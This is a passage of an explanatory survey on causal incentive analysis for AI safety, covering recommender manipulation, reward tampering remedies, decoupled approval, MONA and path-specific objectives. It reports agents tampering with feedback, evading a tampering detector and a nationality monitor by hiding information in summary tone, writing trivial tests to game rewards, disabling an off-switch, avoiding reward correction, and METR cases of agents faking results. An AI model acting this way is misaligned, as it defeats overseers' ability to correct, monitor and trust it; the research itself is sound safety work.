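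| Variable | VoC, original model | VoC, variant | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinion | 0.168 | 0.21 | none |
| Influenced opinion | 0.168 | 0.21 | for users who arrive calm |
| Clicks | 0.368 | 0.41 | for all users |

The designers wanted the ICI on clicks, since a recommender that couldn't influence clicks would be useless. The definition and the graph don't distinguish welcome incentives from unwelcome ones, so someone has to decide which variables the system should leave alone.

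The variant is more surprising because the ICI remains even though the optimal policy agitates nobody. That policy shows calm posts to calm users, who stay calm and click with probability 0.5. If these users still saw the calm post but their opinions turned out as they would have after an inflammatory one, 40% would become agitated, and the click probability would rise to 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.54. There is an ICI because this differs from 0.5.

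A system with an ICI will therefore not necessarily manipulate anyone. In the variant, agitation would bring in more clicks, but the only way to cause it is to show posts that calm users dislike, which loses more clicks than it gains. The incentive would affect the system's behavior if someone added posts that agitate 40% of calm users but are otherwise as popular as calm posts. The system would get 0.54 clicks from each calm user by showing these posts, and its optimal policy would become manipulative without any change to its objective.

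### Side effects and impact penalties

An optimal policy can also change things that don't affect the agent's utility. In another example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob has no ICI on the car because no path leads from it to his utility, but Alice still loses her car.

Carey adds the concept of an impact incentive for such cases in a thesis chapter that extends the earlier papers. The analyst chooses a way to measure the distance between two values of X, a threshold c, and a baseline policy, such as showing everyone calm posts. There is an impact incentive on X if every optimal policy moves X, on average, by more than c from where the baseline policy would have left it.

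The graph admits an impact incentive on X if and only if X and at least one utility node are both descendants of the decision. X doesn't have to affect the utility, but the decision must, because otherwise every policy would be optimal, including the baseline. The criterion covers every variable that admits an ICI, as well as possible side effects such as Alice's car.

A particular model can have an ICI without an impact incentive, or an impact incentive without an ICI. Let the distance be 1 if a user's opinion differs from what it would have been under calm posts, and 0 otherwise. In the original recommender, the optimal policy changes the opinions of 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of users, so there is an impact incentive for any threshold below 0.42. In the variant, the optimal policy changes nobody's opinion, so there is no impact incentive relative to this baseline, even though there is an ICI on influenced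 opinions. The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is instead inflammatory posts for everyone, the variant does have an impact incentive, because the optimal policy keeps 28% of users from becoming agitated.

Some researchers have proposed impact penalties, which reduce an agent's score in proportion to the distance between X and its baseline value. In the original recommender, suppose the system loses 0.2 for each user whose opinion it changes. An inflammatory post then earns 0.56 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44 from a user who arrives calm, less than the 0.5 from a calm post. Any penalty above 0.1 is enough to make the optimal policy switch to calm posts for these users.

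Carey points out that the penalty creates a new path from opinions to utility, because it is part of the utility and depends on influenced opinions. The graph therefore still admits an ICI on opinions, and would do so even if opinions had no effect on clicks. But the penalty changes the direction of the incentive, so the system now gains by keeping opinions where they were. With a penalty of 0.2, showing a calm post to a calm user gives a utility of 0.5, which would fall to 0.44 if the user's opinion changed as an inflammatory post would change it.

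This may be what the designers want. If politically motivated authors are drawing users into extremism, a penalised recommender would gain by suppressing their posts. But users also change their minds for good reasons, and the recommender would gain by preventing that too. Carey therefore recommends impact penalties when designers have a clear idea of how a variable should behave. If they only want the system not to manipulate it, he prefers a path-specific objective, which leaves effects through that variable out of the score.

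Computing the penalty also requires knowing what each user would have thought under the baseline policy, which nobody can observe. Carey suggests comparing the distribution of opinions under the two policies instead, since experiments can measure both. A penalty on that difference is easier to compute but weaker, because it would miss a policy that agitated some users and calmed an equal number of others.

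### Incentives and intentions

A system can have an incentive to change opinions without choosing its posts for that purpose. Several researchers have tried to define what it means for a system to act with such a purpose. Everitt and colleagues describe a 2015 attempt by Max Kleiman-Weiner and others, who used influence diagrams and imagined deleting nodes to find which ones the agent meant to affect. Everitt's group considers this idea more refined than ICI because it picks out only the nodes that determine what an optimal policy does, but says its definition isn't fully formal.

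Kleiman-Weiner and Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, restated the idea using causal models. Their test fixes a variable at the value it has under the agent's chosen action. If some other action would then be at least as good, the agent acted in order to affect the variable. For example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella, because he stands to inherit when Rufus dies. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb, so he intends Rufus's death. He doesn't intend Sibella's death, because he would still plant the bomb if she were going to die anyway.

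Louis might instead want both of them dead and consider either death reason enough to use a bomb. Fixing one death then still leaves him with a reason to act, so the simple test would imply that he intended neither. The definition therefore lets the analyst fix several variables together, provided that no smaller set would remove the agent's reason to act.

The answer also depends on which other actions the analyst considers. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a philanthropist gains one unit of utility for each school or clinic he supports and loses one unit to overhead. He picks a programme with 5 schools and 4 clinics, worth 8, over one with 2 schools and 5 clinics, worth 6. If the 5 schools were guaranteed whichever programme he chose, the second would be worth 9 and he would switch, so the definition counts only the schools as intended. If the analyst compares his choice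 only with doing nothing, both schools and clinics count. Earlier work compared an action with every alternative, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the analyst choose a reference set and accept that people may disagree about the right one.

They also define an agent as intending a particular outcome when it intends to affect the variable and the outcome is the best one it considers possible. Ward and colleagues show that this definition fails for a video recommender whose users sometimes fall asleep with the app running. If sleeping users produce the most watch time, the definition implies that the system intends users to watch in their sleep, which it can't influence, and doesn't intend the viewing it actually causes. Ward and colleagues' own definition applies the fix-and-compare test to specific outcomes in specific circumstances. They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome,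 its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

Intention depends on the agent's own model, which may be wrong. For example, a man on his way to kill his uncle loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He didn't intend this death, because in his model the pedestrian was someone else. An ICI, by contrast, is a property of the analyst's model of the real environment. Ward and colleagues also give a version of their definition of intention that relies only on behaviour, and they try it out on language models.

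To test whether the recommender in the original model intends to change opinions, we can compare its policy with one that shows calm posts to calm users. If opinions were going to turn out as the inflammatory posts make them anyway, a calm post would get 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.56 clicks from users who arrive calm, the same as the inflammatory post. Because the calm post would do just as well, the recommender does intend to change opinions, though it only narrowly meets the test.

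If inflammatory posts agitated 70% of calm users, they would get 0.62 clicks, while calm posts would get 0.57 even if users were guaranteed to end up with the same opinions. The calm post would no longer be as good, so by this test the system would stop intending to affect opinions even though it would affect more of them. This happens because agitation adds the most clicks when the post is also inflammatory, so agitated users alone aren't enough to make the calm post competitive.

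Carey proposes an inverse test that handles this case. An agent has what he calls subtractive intent if its optimal policy would do no better than the alternative after losing only its influence on the variable. Inflammatory posts meet this condition because they would get 0.2 if they left calm users calm, well below the 0.5 from calm posts. He calls the earlier kind of intent additive. The variant has neither kind with respect to opinions, which fits its optimal policy of leaving calm users alone.

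The graph alone doesn't show any of these distinctions. Ward and colleagues prove that their notion of intention has the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive (ICI), and Carey extends the proof to subtractive intent. To tell an intention from an unused incentive, an analyst needs numerical values for the model or experiments.

### What a positive verdict is worth

The ICI criterion is arguably too easy to meet. It marks every variable between the decision and the utility, which could be most of the variables in a detailed diagram of a capable system. The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. In the recommender, let p be the probability that an inflammatory post agitates a calm user. When p is below 0.5, letting opinions change as an inflammatory post would change them adds 0.1p clicks per calm user. When p is above 0.5, preventing the change of opinion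 loses 0.6p clicks per calm user. The graph is the same for every p, although the incentive is worth 0.001 clicks per calm user at p = 0.01 and 0.6 at p = 1.

It is also not known how often an incentive is present when the graph admits it. For d-separation, a theorem shows that variables connected in the graph are dependent in almost all models. Carey suggests that something similar might hold for incentives, but this was still unproven in 2024. The recommender fits the pattern because, with its other numbers fixed, the ICI on opinions vanishes only at p = 0. If that is typical, an incentive that the graph admits is nearly always present, and the only remaining question, though the most important one, is how strong it is.

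The objection doesn't apply to findings that there is no incentive, which hold whatever the numbers are. The soundness proof doesn't assume that the policy is optimal, so the result also covers a half-trained system. A designer can therefore change the objective to remove the path without measuring how strong the incentive was.

The test can also rule out incentives in systems that make several decisions, although positive results are harder to interpret there. Carey's example is a lock with the combination 9, 9. If the system enters 9 first, the second digit determines whether the lock opens, so there is an ICI on it. If the system enters 8 first, the second digit makes no difference. The incentive at one decision can thus depend on the policy at another. But if the analyst treats all the other decisions as chance nodes and finds no path, there is no incentive, whatever the system does at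 those decisions.

Carey and colleagues warn that finding no ICI on a variable can be falsely reassuring if another variable acts as a proxy. Suppose an analyst splits influenced opinions into anger, which makes users click, and political views, which don't. Posts affect both. The system has no ICI on political views, but it still gains by making users angry, and the posts that anger them may also change their views.

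Whether a graph admits an ICI can also depend on the choice of decision-maker, as in the actor-critic case. Carey finds that the graph of a Q-learning system admits an ICI on the future state of the environment if the whole system is the agent, but not if the agent is only the part that picks the action with the highest predicted reward. The future state meets the impact criterion in both graphs because it is downstream of the decision. An analyst who finds no ICI on a variable that matters should therefore check for an impact incentive too.

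## Redesigning training so that tampering with feedback does not pay

A designer can remove an instrumental control incentive by changing the objective so that the causal path that creates the incentive disappears. This matters most for the variables that produce the reward. If the post recommender could make its click counter record a click for every user, it would score 1 per user, compared with the 0.632 it gets with the best choice of posts.

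Reward tampering means raising measured reward by interfering with the process that produces it. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use influence diagrams to work out which training designs encourage tampering. They distinguish tampering from gaming, in which the agent exploits a reward function that works as built but rewards the wrong thing.

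### The paths that make tampering pay

An agent can tamper with the reward function, with the feedback that trains the function, or with the information that the function receives about the world.

| Target | Path that creates the incentive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | action → reward function → reward | A game-playing agent uses a bug to run its own code and set its score |
| Feedback | action → feedback → reward function → reward | An agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer writes its own update |
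| Inputs | action → sensors → observation → reward | A self-driving car uses a GPS bug to appear to be at its destination |

The bug in the first example exists in some versions of Super Mario, while the other two examples are hypothetical. In each case the designers want the agent to earn reward by changing the state of the world, but the path in the table lets it earn reward without doing so. Everitt and colleagues treat feedback tampering as a form of reward function tampering because it changes the function that computes later rewards.

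The running example is a small gridworld in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Two parameters, each +1 or −1, set the rewards for a rock and a diamond. The agent can flip a parameter by stepping on that parameter's tile. If it steps on the user's tile, the user sets both parameters to the intended values. A standard reinforcement learning agent sets both parameters to +1 and collects all the rocks and diamonds.

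Flipping a parameter and visiting the user both change the reward function, and only the designers' intentions determine which is tampering and which is legitimate. The boundary between tampering and gaming also depends on those intentions. Some people suspect that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes. Everitt and colleagues would call this reward tampering if the algorithm's task is to serve useful content.

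### Judging the future by the current reward function

Let S_t be the state of the world at step t and Θ_t the reward function in force at that step. At step k, a standard agent maximises the sum of later rewards R(S_t; Θ_t), which it can raise by changing Θ_t. Jürgen Schmidhuber met this problem in 2007 when he was designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. His solution was to have the program score simulated futures with the reward function it has now, so that it maximises

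Σ R(S_t; Θ_k), summed over later steps t.

The agent's action at step k comes too late to affect Θ_k, so rewriting a later reward function no longer raises the score directly.

An agent of this type changes its objective whenever its reward function changes. It might push rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, clear them out to make room for diamonds. Two versions of the design differ in whether the agent plans for such changes.

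A version of the agent that plans ahead predicts that its later actions will serve the later reward function. This creates an indirect path, action → later reward function → later action → state → reward as judged by the current reward function, so the agent benefits from keeping its current reward function. In the gridworld, it avoids the user and collects rocks.

The other version chooses each action as if all its later actions would serve the current reward function. A change to that function makes no difference to its plans, so it has no incentive to cause or prevent one. In the gridworld, it doesn't go out of its way to avoid the user, who corrects the reward function, and it ends up collecting diamonds.

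The recommender model illustrates how much a system can gain by preserving its reward function. Suppose the system serves a new group of users in each of eleven sessions. After the first session, the developers check whether posts changed anyone's opinion. If so, they add a penalty of 0.2 per changed opinion, which would make the system show calm posts to calm users and reduce clicks from 0.632 to 0.59 per user. A system that plans for this and judges every session by clicks alone would show calm users calm posts in the first session to avoid the penalty. It would lose 0.042 clicks per user in that session but avoid the same loss in each of the ten later sessions. A system that ignores future changes to its reward function would show everyone inflammatory posts from the start, and the developers would notice and add the penalty.

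Everitt and colleagues prove their result for the planning version under three assumptions:

1. The reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions.
2. It carries no information about how the world works.
3. Rewards depend on the state of the world and not on what the reward function will be later.

Under these assumptions the agent's only possible incentive regarding the reward function is to preserve it. But if other agents can read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. If users' reactions to a change would be informative, the agent might change the function to learn from them. The version that ignores changes doesn't need the second assumption, because it plans as if it would never observe later reward functions.

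The choice between the versions depends on whether designers care more about protecting the reward function from accidents or about being able to correct it. The learning algorithm may also determine which version they get. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of Sarsa naturally plan for changes, while Q-learning ignores them. This fits Langlois and Everitt's off-switch experiment, in which empirical Sarsa disabled the switch and Q-learning left it alone.

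### Learning from feedback that the agent can't steer

An agent that ignores later corrections also can't prepare for them. Designers who expect to keep correcting the reward function may prefer an agent that treats each correction as evidence about what they want.

One such design, direct learning, removes the implemented reward function from the diagram. The reward depends on the intended reward function, a hidden variable that the agent can't affect and can learn about only through data from the user, such as ratings, demonstrations or corrections. Falsifying the data wouldn't change what the user wants, and the data affect the reward only through the agent's later decisions. The agent can therefore gain only by making the data more informative. In the gridworld, an agent that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible to find out what to collect.

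This incentive is usually welcome, but it could lead an agent to interrogate the user forcefully. The design also depends on a model of how the user's data relate to the user's wishes. Nobody observes the intended reward function, so the agent can't learn this model from experience and the designers have to supply it. They often assume that users act more or less rationally towards their goals, but this assumption fits poorly with data that the agent has tampered with. If the model is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

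A second design uses counterfactual feedback. The agent maximises the reward function that its users' feedback would have produced if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. In the gridworld, the safe policy could be to walk to the user and stay there, which would produce a reward function that rewards diamonds. For a recommender that learns its reward function from users' ratings, the safe policy could be to show everyone calm posts. The system would then gain nothing by agitating users, because its reward function would depend on the ratings they would have given if they had stayed calm.

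Counterfactual feedback doesn't require designers to specify how feedback relates to wishes. Instead, the agent has to estimate feedback that nobody gave, which it can do only if users respond to events the same way under both policies. The agent may still seek information about what that feedback would have been. It may also ignore a real correction that users would not have made under the safe policy, such as one responding to harm it has just caused.

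Both designs can take a lot of computation. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining them with an agent that ignores future changes to its learning process. Such an agent would plan for corrections to its reward function but wouldn't resist if the users replaced the way it learns from them.

### Rewards based on what the agent believes

A secure reward function can still receive false information. In another version of the gridworld, the agent sees only the four tiles to its top right, and the reward function counts the diamonds that appear in the agent's view of the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to its view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering its view with them and walking to the goal.

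The agent finds its way using the same view that the reward function uses, so faking observations makes it harder for the agent to navigate. If the reward function had its own camera, the agent could fool it without obscuring its own view, and the incentive to tamper would be stronger.

In principle, a reward function that takes the entire history of actions and observations as input can solve the problem. It could reward the agent only for following one policy known to complete the task. But a designer who already had that policy could simply program the agent to follow it.

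In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed a more practical solution, in which the reward function receives the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond to its lens still believes no diamond is there, so it gets no reward for the picture.

This moves the problem to the predictive model that forms the beliefs. Suppose the model represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1). If an update reverses the order of the states, the same belief becomes (0.1, 0.9), and an unchanged reward function will reward the wrong behaviour. An agent that plans for such updates has an incentive to preserve its predictive model. Ignoring them when planning removes this incentive, provided that the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

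Belief-based rewards work only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent could gain reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. The agent's observations must also show, at least sometimes, whether it is making progress.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent can combine belief-based rewards with the version of current-reward-function optimisation that ignores later changes to that function. Under their assumptions, the agent then has no instrumental incentive to tamper with the reward function or its inputs. It could still damage a sensor as a side effect, and the designers still have to write a good reward function.

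### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents algorithms for training neural networks that can influence all their feedback. A supervisor rates actions with their long-term consequences in mind, so the agent can maximise its next rating and disregard later ones. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and learns only from the supervisor's rating of the other.

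For example, suppose working deserves a rating of 1 and tampering a rating of 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. If the agent asked about the action it took, working would be rated 1 and tampering 10. With decoupling, the agent asks about an action chosen independently of the one it took. If it tampers with probability p, the average rating is 1 + 10p for working and 10p for tampering, so working is rated 1 higher on average whatever p is.

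The general proof concerns policy gradients, a method that makes highly rated actions more likely. When the agent asks about action k in state s, it changes its policy in proportion to

(true rating + error) × ∇ log π(k | s),

where the second factor is the direction that makes k more likely. The error depends only on the action the agent carried out, so it is independent of k. The average contribution of the error is therefore its own average multiplied by the average of ∇ log π(k | s), which is always zero. On average, the agent learns exactly what it would have learned from honest ratings. Uesato and colleagues also prove that a Q-learning version converges to the policy with the best true ratings, as long as it corrects for asking about some actions more often than others.

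The proofs assume that tampering shifts the ratings of all actions by the same amount. If agitating users made them rate inflammatory posts higher than calm ones, the guarantee wouldn't apply. Some assumption of this kind is needed, because no algorithm could learn anything if tampering replaced every rating with the same number. The supervisor must also be able to judge long-term consequences accurately.

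Uesato and colleagues tested the method in *REALab* (2020), a platform of simulated 3D rooms in which the distance between two blocks encodes the feedback that the agent learns from. The agent can change this feedback by pushing or carrying the blocks. In the main task, it collects small apples worth 1 each and a large apple worth 10. The large apple is behind a door that the agent unlocks by standing on a sensor, and taking that apple ends the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

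| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards beyond the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

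The last row gives the rate for an agent that had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so that rate presumably reflects accidents. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched it. Without decoupling, agents that learned from approval tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but didn't look for opportunities to tamper. The diagram predicts this when the objective leaves out later ratings but the current rating still depends on the action.

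The detector penalised suspected tampering and ended the episode when its confidence was high. The detector had worked well on an agent that had not trained against it, but the new agent learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

These experiments used two training runs for most agents, and the ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards, not from people. The *REALab* paper also acknowledges that tampering is less likely in its environment than in the real world, because the blocks are less closely connected to the task than human feedback would be.

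### MONA: one step at a time

Language models often work in several steps, and an early step can affect how someone evaluates a later one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) define multi-step reward hacking as earning a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains each step separately and relies on an overseer for foresight.

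In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent chooses its action at step i to maximise the immediate reward plus the expected sum of all later rewards. A MONA agent maximises

rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must base this estimate on whether the action looks sensible, without observing what it led to.

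The two methods have different control incentives. Let s_i be the state that results from action a_i. With ordinary training, the diagram has paths of the form

a_i → s_i → s_{i+1} → … → r_j

to the reward r_j at every later step, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on every later state and reward. With MONA, the only utility nodes for a_i are its own immediate reward and approval. Later states still follow from the action, but no path leads from them to either of these nodes. The theorem in *MONA* therefore says that the agent has a control incentive on s_i and on its current reward and approval, but not on s_{i+1} or anything after it.

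Because a MONA agent is rewarded for approval, it could still gain by persuading the overseer that a bad action is good. It could also happen to take the first step of a hack, if that step looked useful in itself, and then exploit the result. Farquhar and colleagues stress that the method removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A model might also hack because of goals it picked up elsewhere in its training.

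Optimising one step at a time need not make the agent short-sighted. If the overseer's approval equals the expected later reward under an optimal policy, the MONA policy is optimal. If the approval equals the expected later reward under an expert's policy, the MONA policy does at least as well as the expert in every state, so it can improve on imitating the expert.

### What happened in the MONA experiments

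Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards. Two of the environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and had two steps each.

In the first environment, the model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. Another model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The reward for the code depends mainly on the share of those tests it passes, so the model can tamper with its later evaluation by writing easy tests.

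After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training was writing the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, every test used an already sorted list, and the model's code returned its input unchanged, while the MONA model's code sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, MONA earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

The researchers had told the model to act as a "bad programmer" because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve with training. They think this subtly affected what it explored and learned.

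In the second environment, the model must summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application based only on its summary. A monitor penalises summaries that refer to nationality. In the invented data, the correct answer matches nationality every time but matches the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best average score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

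The MONA model came close to this score, and the ordinarily trained model exceeded it. Both avoided almost all of the monitor's penalties. The ordinarily trained model had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing similar finances more favourably for Welsh applicants than for English ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinarily trained model's score against the original answers fell sharply, while the MONA model's score stayed about the same.

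The hiding developed in two stages. At first, the biased summaries also swayed an untrained copy of the model. Later, the trained model became better than the untrained copy at decoding its own summaries, which suggests that the two steps had become coordinated during training.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a gridworld in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole for twice the reward. Blocking the camera tampers with the reward function's inputs. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for neural-network runs from the published data. After ordinary training, agents hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. After MONA, they hacked the reward 0% of the time and behaved as intended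 99.9% of the time.

A method might prevent hacking only by keeping the agent from discovering the hack. To test whether this explained MONA's results, Farquhar and colleagues started training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the hack in about the time it took to learn the task from scratch, so MONA must have changed which behaviour training reinforced.

They also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. Longer horizons helped when the approval was noisy, but the hack returned once the horizon was long enough. The agent could safely look further ahead if it needed more boxes to block the camera. Designers of real systems will not usually know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to choose a cautious limit.

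### How to produce the approval, and what it costs

MONA protects against hacking only if the approval does not depend on outcomes. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues tried to automate approval by giving each summary to a frozen copy of the model and scoring the copy's decision. The trained model quickly learned to write summaries that conveyed nationality to the copy, and hacking returned. In the diagram, this form of approval adds a path from the summary through the copy's decision to the utility.

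They describe a range of ways for the overseer to evaluate an action. The safest is to predict whether the action would help if the overseer completed the task. This is also the most restrictive, since the agent learns only to take steps that the overseer could build on. They expect it will often be better to predict how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without watching it do so. Overseers could also consult a prediction market, but its traders might notice a hidden code that raises reward and bid up the action's approval without telling anyone why. At the other end of the range, the overseer plays out the whole task in the real environment and rewards the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

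MONA's drawback is that agents won't learn good strategies whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A MONA agent would be unlikely to learn such a move. In Go this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning perfectly. When the reward may be wrong, a strategy that nobody understands may be brilliant or a hack, and a MONA agent is unlikely to learn it in either case.

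MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. For example, in the programming environment, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Designers therefore have to divide tasks into steps small enough for an overseer to judge. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for existing systems because they considered those systems too weak, and the stakes too low, to justify its drawbacks. They advised more monitoring instead, but warned that training a capable agent against a monitor can teach it to evade the monitor.

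Heath tested approval from an imperfect learned model. He trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. In his best run the agent never hacked the reward, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time. These runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings were run only once. An agent that fails most of the time has little chance to hack, so the absence of hacking may be due more to weak training than to safe approval.

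### Tampering in trained language models

The MONA experiments are the cleanest evidence that the predicted incentives affect trained language models. Both training methods used the same rewards, and reward hacking appeared only when later rewards influenced the training of earlier steps. But the researchers built these environments to make hacking possible, so the results don't show how often it happens elsewhere.

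According to Heath, earlier work by Denison and colleagues in 2024 showed that language models trained with human feedback can progress from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to subtler forms of reward tampering. This matters for incentive analysis because a diagram of one training task can't show what a model will carry over from another task.

More recent reports mostly concern agents that use tools over many steps. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes agents that make the tool calls a task requires but ignore the results. It attributes much of this to rewards that depend only on the final outcome, and suggests checking individual steps or using methods such as MONA. This behavior is gaming rather than tampering, though, because it leaves the process that computes the reward intact.

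OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly to be trying to understand an evaluation's scorer, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. These cases show that agents in use can behave in ways that incentive analysis warns about, but they don't show that a particular reward taught them to. Finding that out requires knowing how the developers trained them, and METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models and analyse their training data.

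## Redesigning training so that manipulating users does not pay

Even if nobody can tamper with the click counter or the feedback, the post recommender can still earn more clicks by changing its users' opinions. In the original model it does this by showing everyone inflammatory posts, and the extra clicks are genuine. Its designers could try to reward the right opinions as well as clicks, but they would first have to decide what users ought to think. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) instead proposes keeping the reward for clicks but giving the system no credit during training for clicks it gains by changing opinions.

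### Delicate variables

Farquhar and colleagues call a variable delicate if it is both subtle, meaning hard to write a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. A user's political beliefs are an example.

A variable can also be subtle for other reasons. The designers of a trading system might know exactly which share price they would like, but the law may forbid them to reward the system for moving it. A reward function is subtle because a modified version might no longer penalise the agent for modifying it, so reward tampering is a special case of the same problem.

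The rest of the environment is robust, meaning designers can reward it in the usual way. In the recommender, influenced opinions are delicate and clicks are robust. Designers have to decide for themselves which parts are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision.

### How a path-specific objective works

A path-specific objective counts a decision's effects along some causal paths and ignores those along others. Designers can build one in four steps:

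1. Name the delicate variable. For the recommender, this is the influenced opinion I.
2. Choose a baseline decision, such as a calm post.
3. Compute the utility of each possible decision as if the delicate variable had evolved under the baseline. Everything else responds to the actual decision.
4. Train the system on the result.

Step 3 uses a nested counterfactual. The system maximises E_π[U_{I_calm}] instead of expected clicks, E_π[U]. This objective is the expected number of clicks if each user had the opinion they would have held after seeing a calm post. In this model a calm post never changes anyone's opinion, so the objective uses the opinion each user arrived with.

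| User on arrival | Post | Actual clicks | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | calm | 0.50 | **0.50** |
| Calm | inflammatory | **0.56** | 0.20 |
| Agitated | calm | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Agitated | inflammatory | **0.80** | **0.80** |

For a calm user, the path-specific score of an inflammatory post is only 0.2, which is the click rate of someone who sees such a post and stays calm. The optimal policy therefore shows calm users calm posts. Clicks per user fall about 7%, from 0.632 to 0.59, and the share of users who are agitated after reading falls from 72% to 30%.

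The remaining 30% arrived agitated, and they still see inflammatory posts. The objective no longer rewards the system for making people agitated, but it still rewards showing these posts to people who already are.

A path-specific objective computes the score from a modified diagram that omits the arrow from posts to influenced opinions, although posts can still change opinions in the world. No directed path in that diagram runs from the decision through opinions to clicks, so the diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on opinions. Unlike an impact penalty, the objective also gives the system no reason to protect existing opinions.

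Farquhar and colleagues show this in a toy environment where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1 and a short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. The researchers then treated the person's position as the delicate variable and scored each plan as if the person stayed put. Under this scoring, pushing the person did not open the short path, so the agent took the long one. It could still respond to accidents, though. When 10% of its actions were random, it sometimes knocked the person in by mistake and then took the short path, which raised its average return to 1.43.

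### Longer tasks and three kinds of baseline

If the recommender serves the same user repeatedly, a post can affect that user's opinions and clicks in every later session. Farquhar and colleagues assume a policy for the later decisions, then remove the current decision's influence on every later value of the delicate variable. This includes indirect influence through robust variables. For example, the system might get users to spend more time on the site, which could change their opinions.

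Experiments alone can't determine the score beyond a single step. Suppose a post makes a user come back the next day. The score includes the clicks that result directly from the visit, but not those gained because posts seen during the visit change the user's opinions. Computing it requires knowing both how the user's opinions would develop without the visit and how the same user would click during it. Analysts can work this out in a simulation. Without one, they need assumptions, such as that the unmodelled causes are independent.

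Designers also have to estimate how the delicate variable would evolve under the baseline. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three methods:

| Method | How the variable evolves in the score | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | As it would under a trusted policy | Designers can simulate the whole system |
| State baseline | By a rule that the designers write | They know how the variable tends to change |
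| Fixed state | It keeps its current value | They can record it and expect little change |

In each case, the incentive returns if the estimate depends on anything the current decision affects. Several remedies for reward tampering fit this scheme. Current-reward-function optimisation uses a fixed state, and counterfactual feedback uses a policy baseline.

### The recommender experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested all three methods on a simulated news site from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). The site has ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender picks an article for each visitor and receives a reward of 1 for a click. Clicking makes users visit more often, and being shown a type of article makes them more interested in it.

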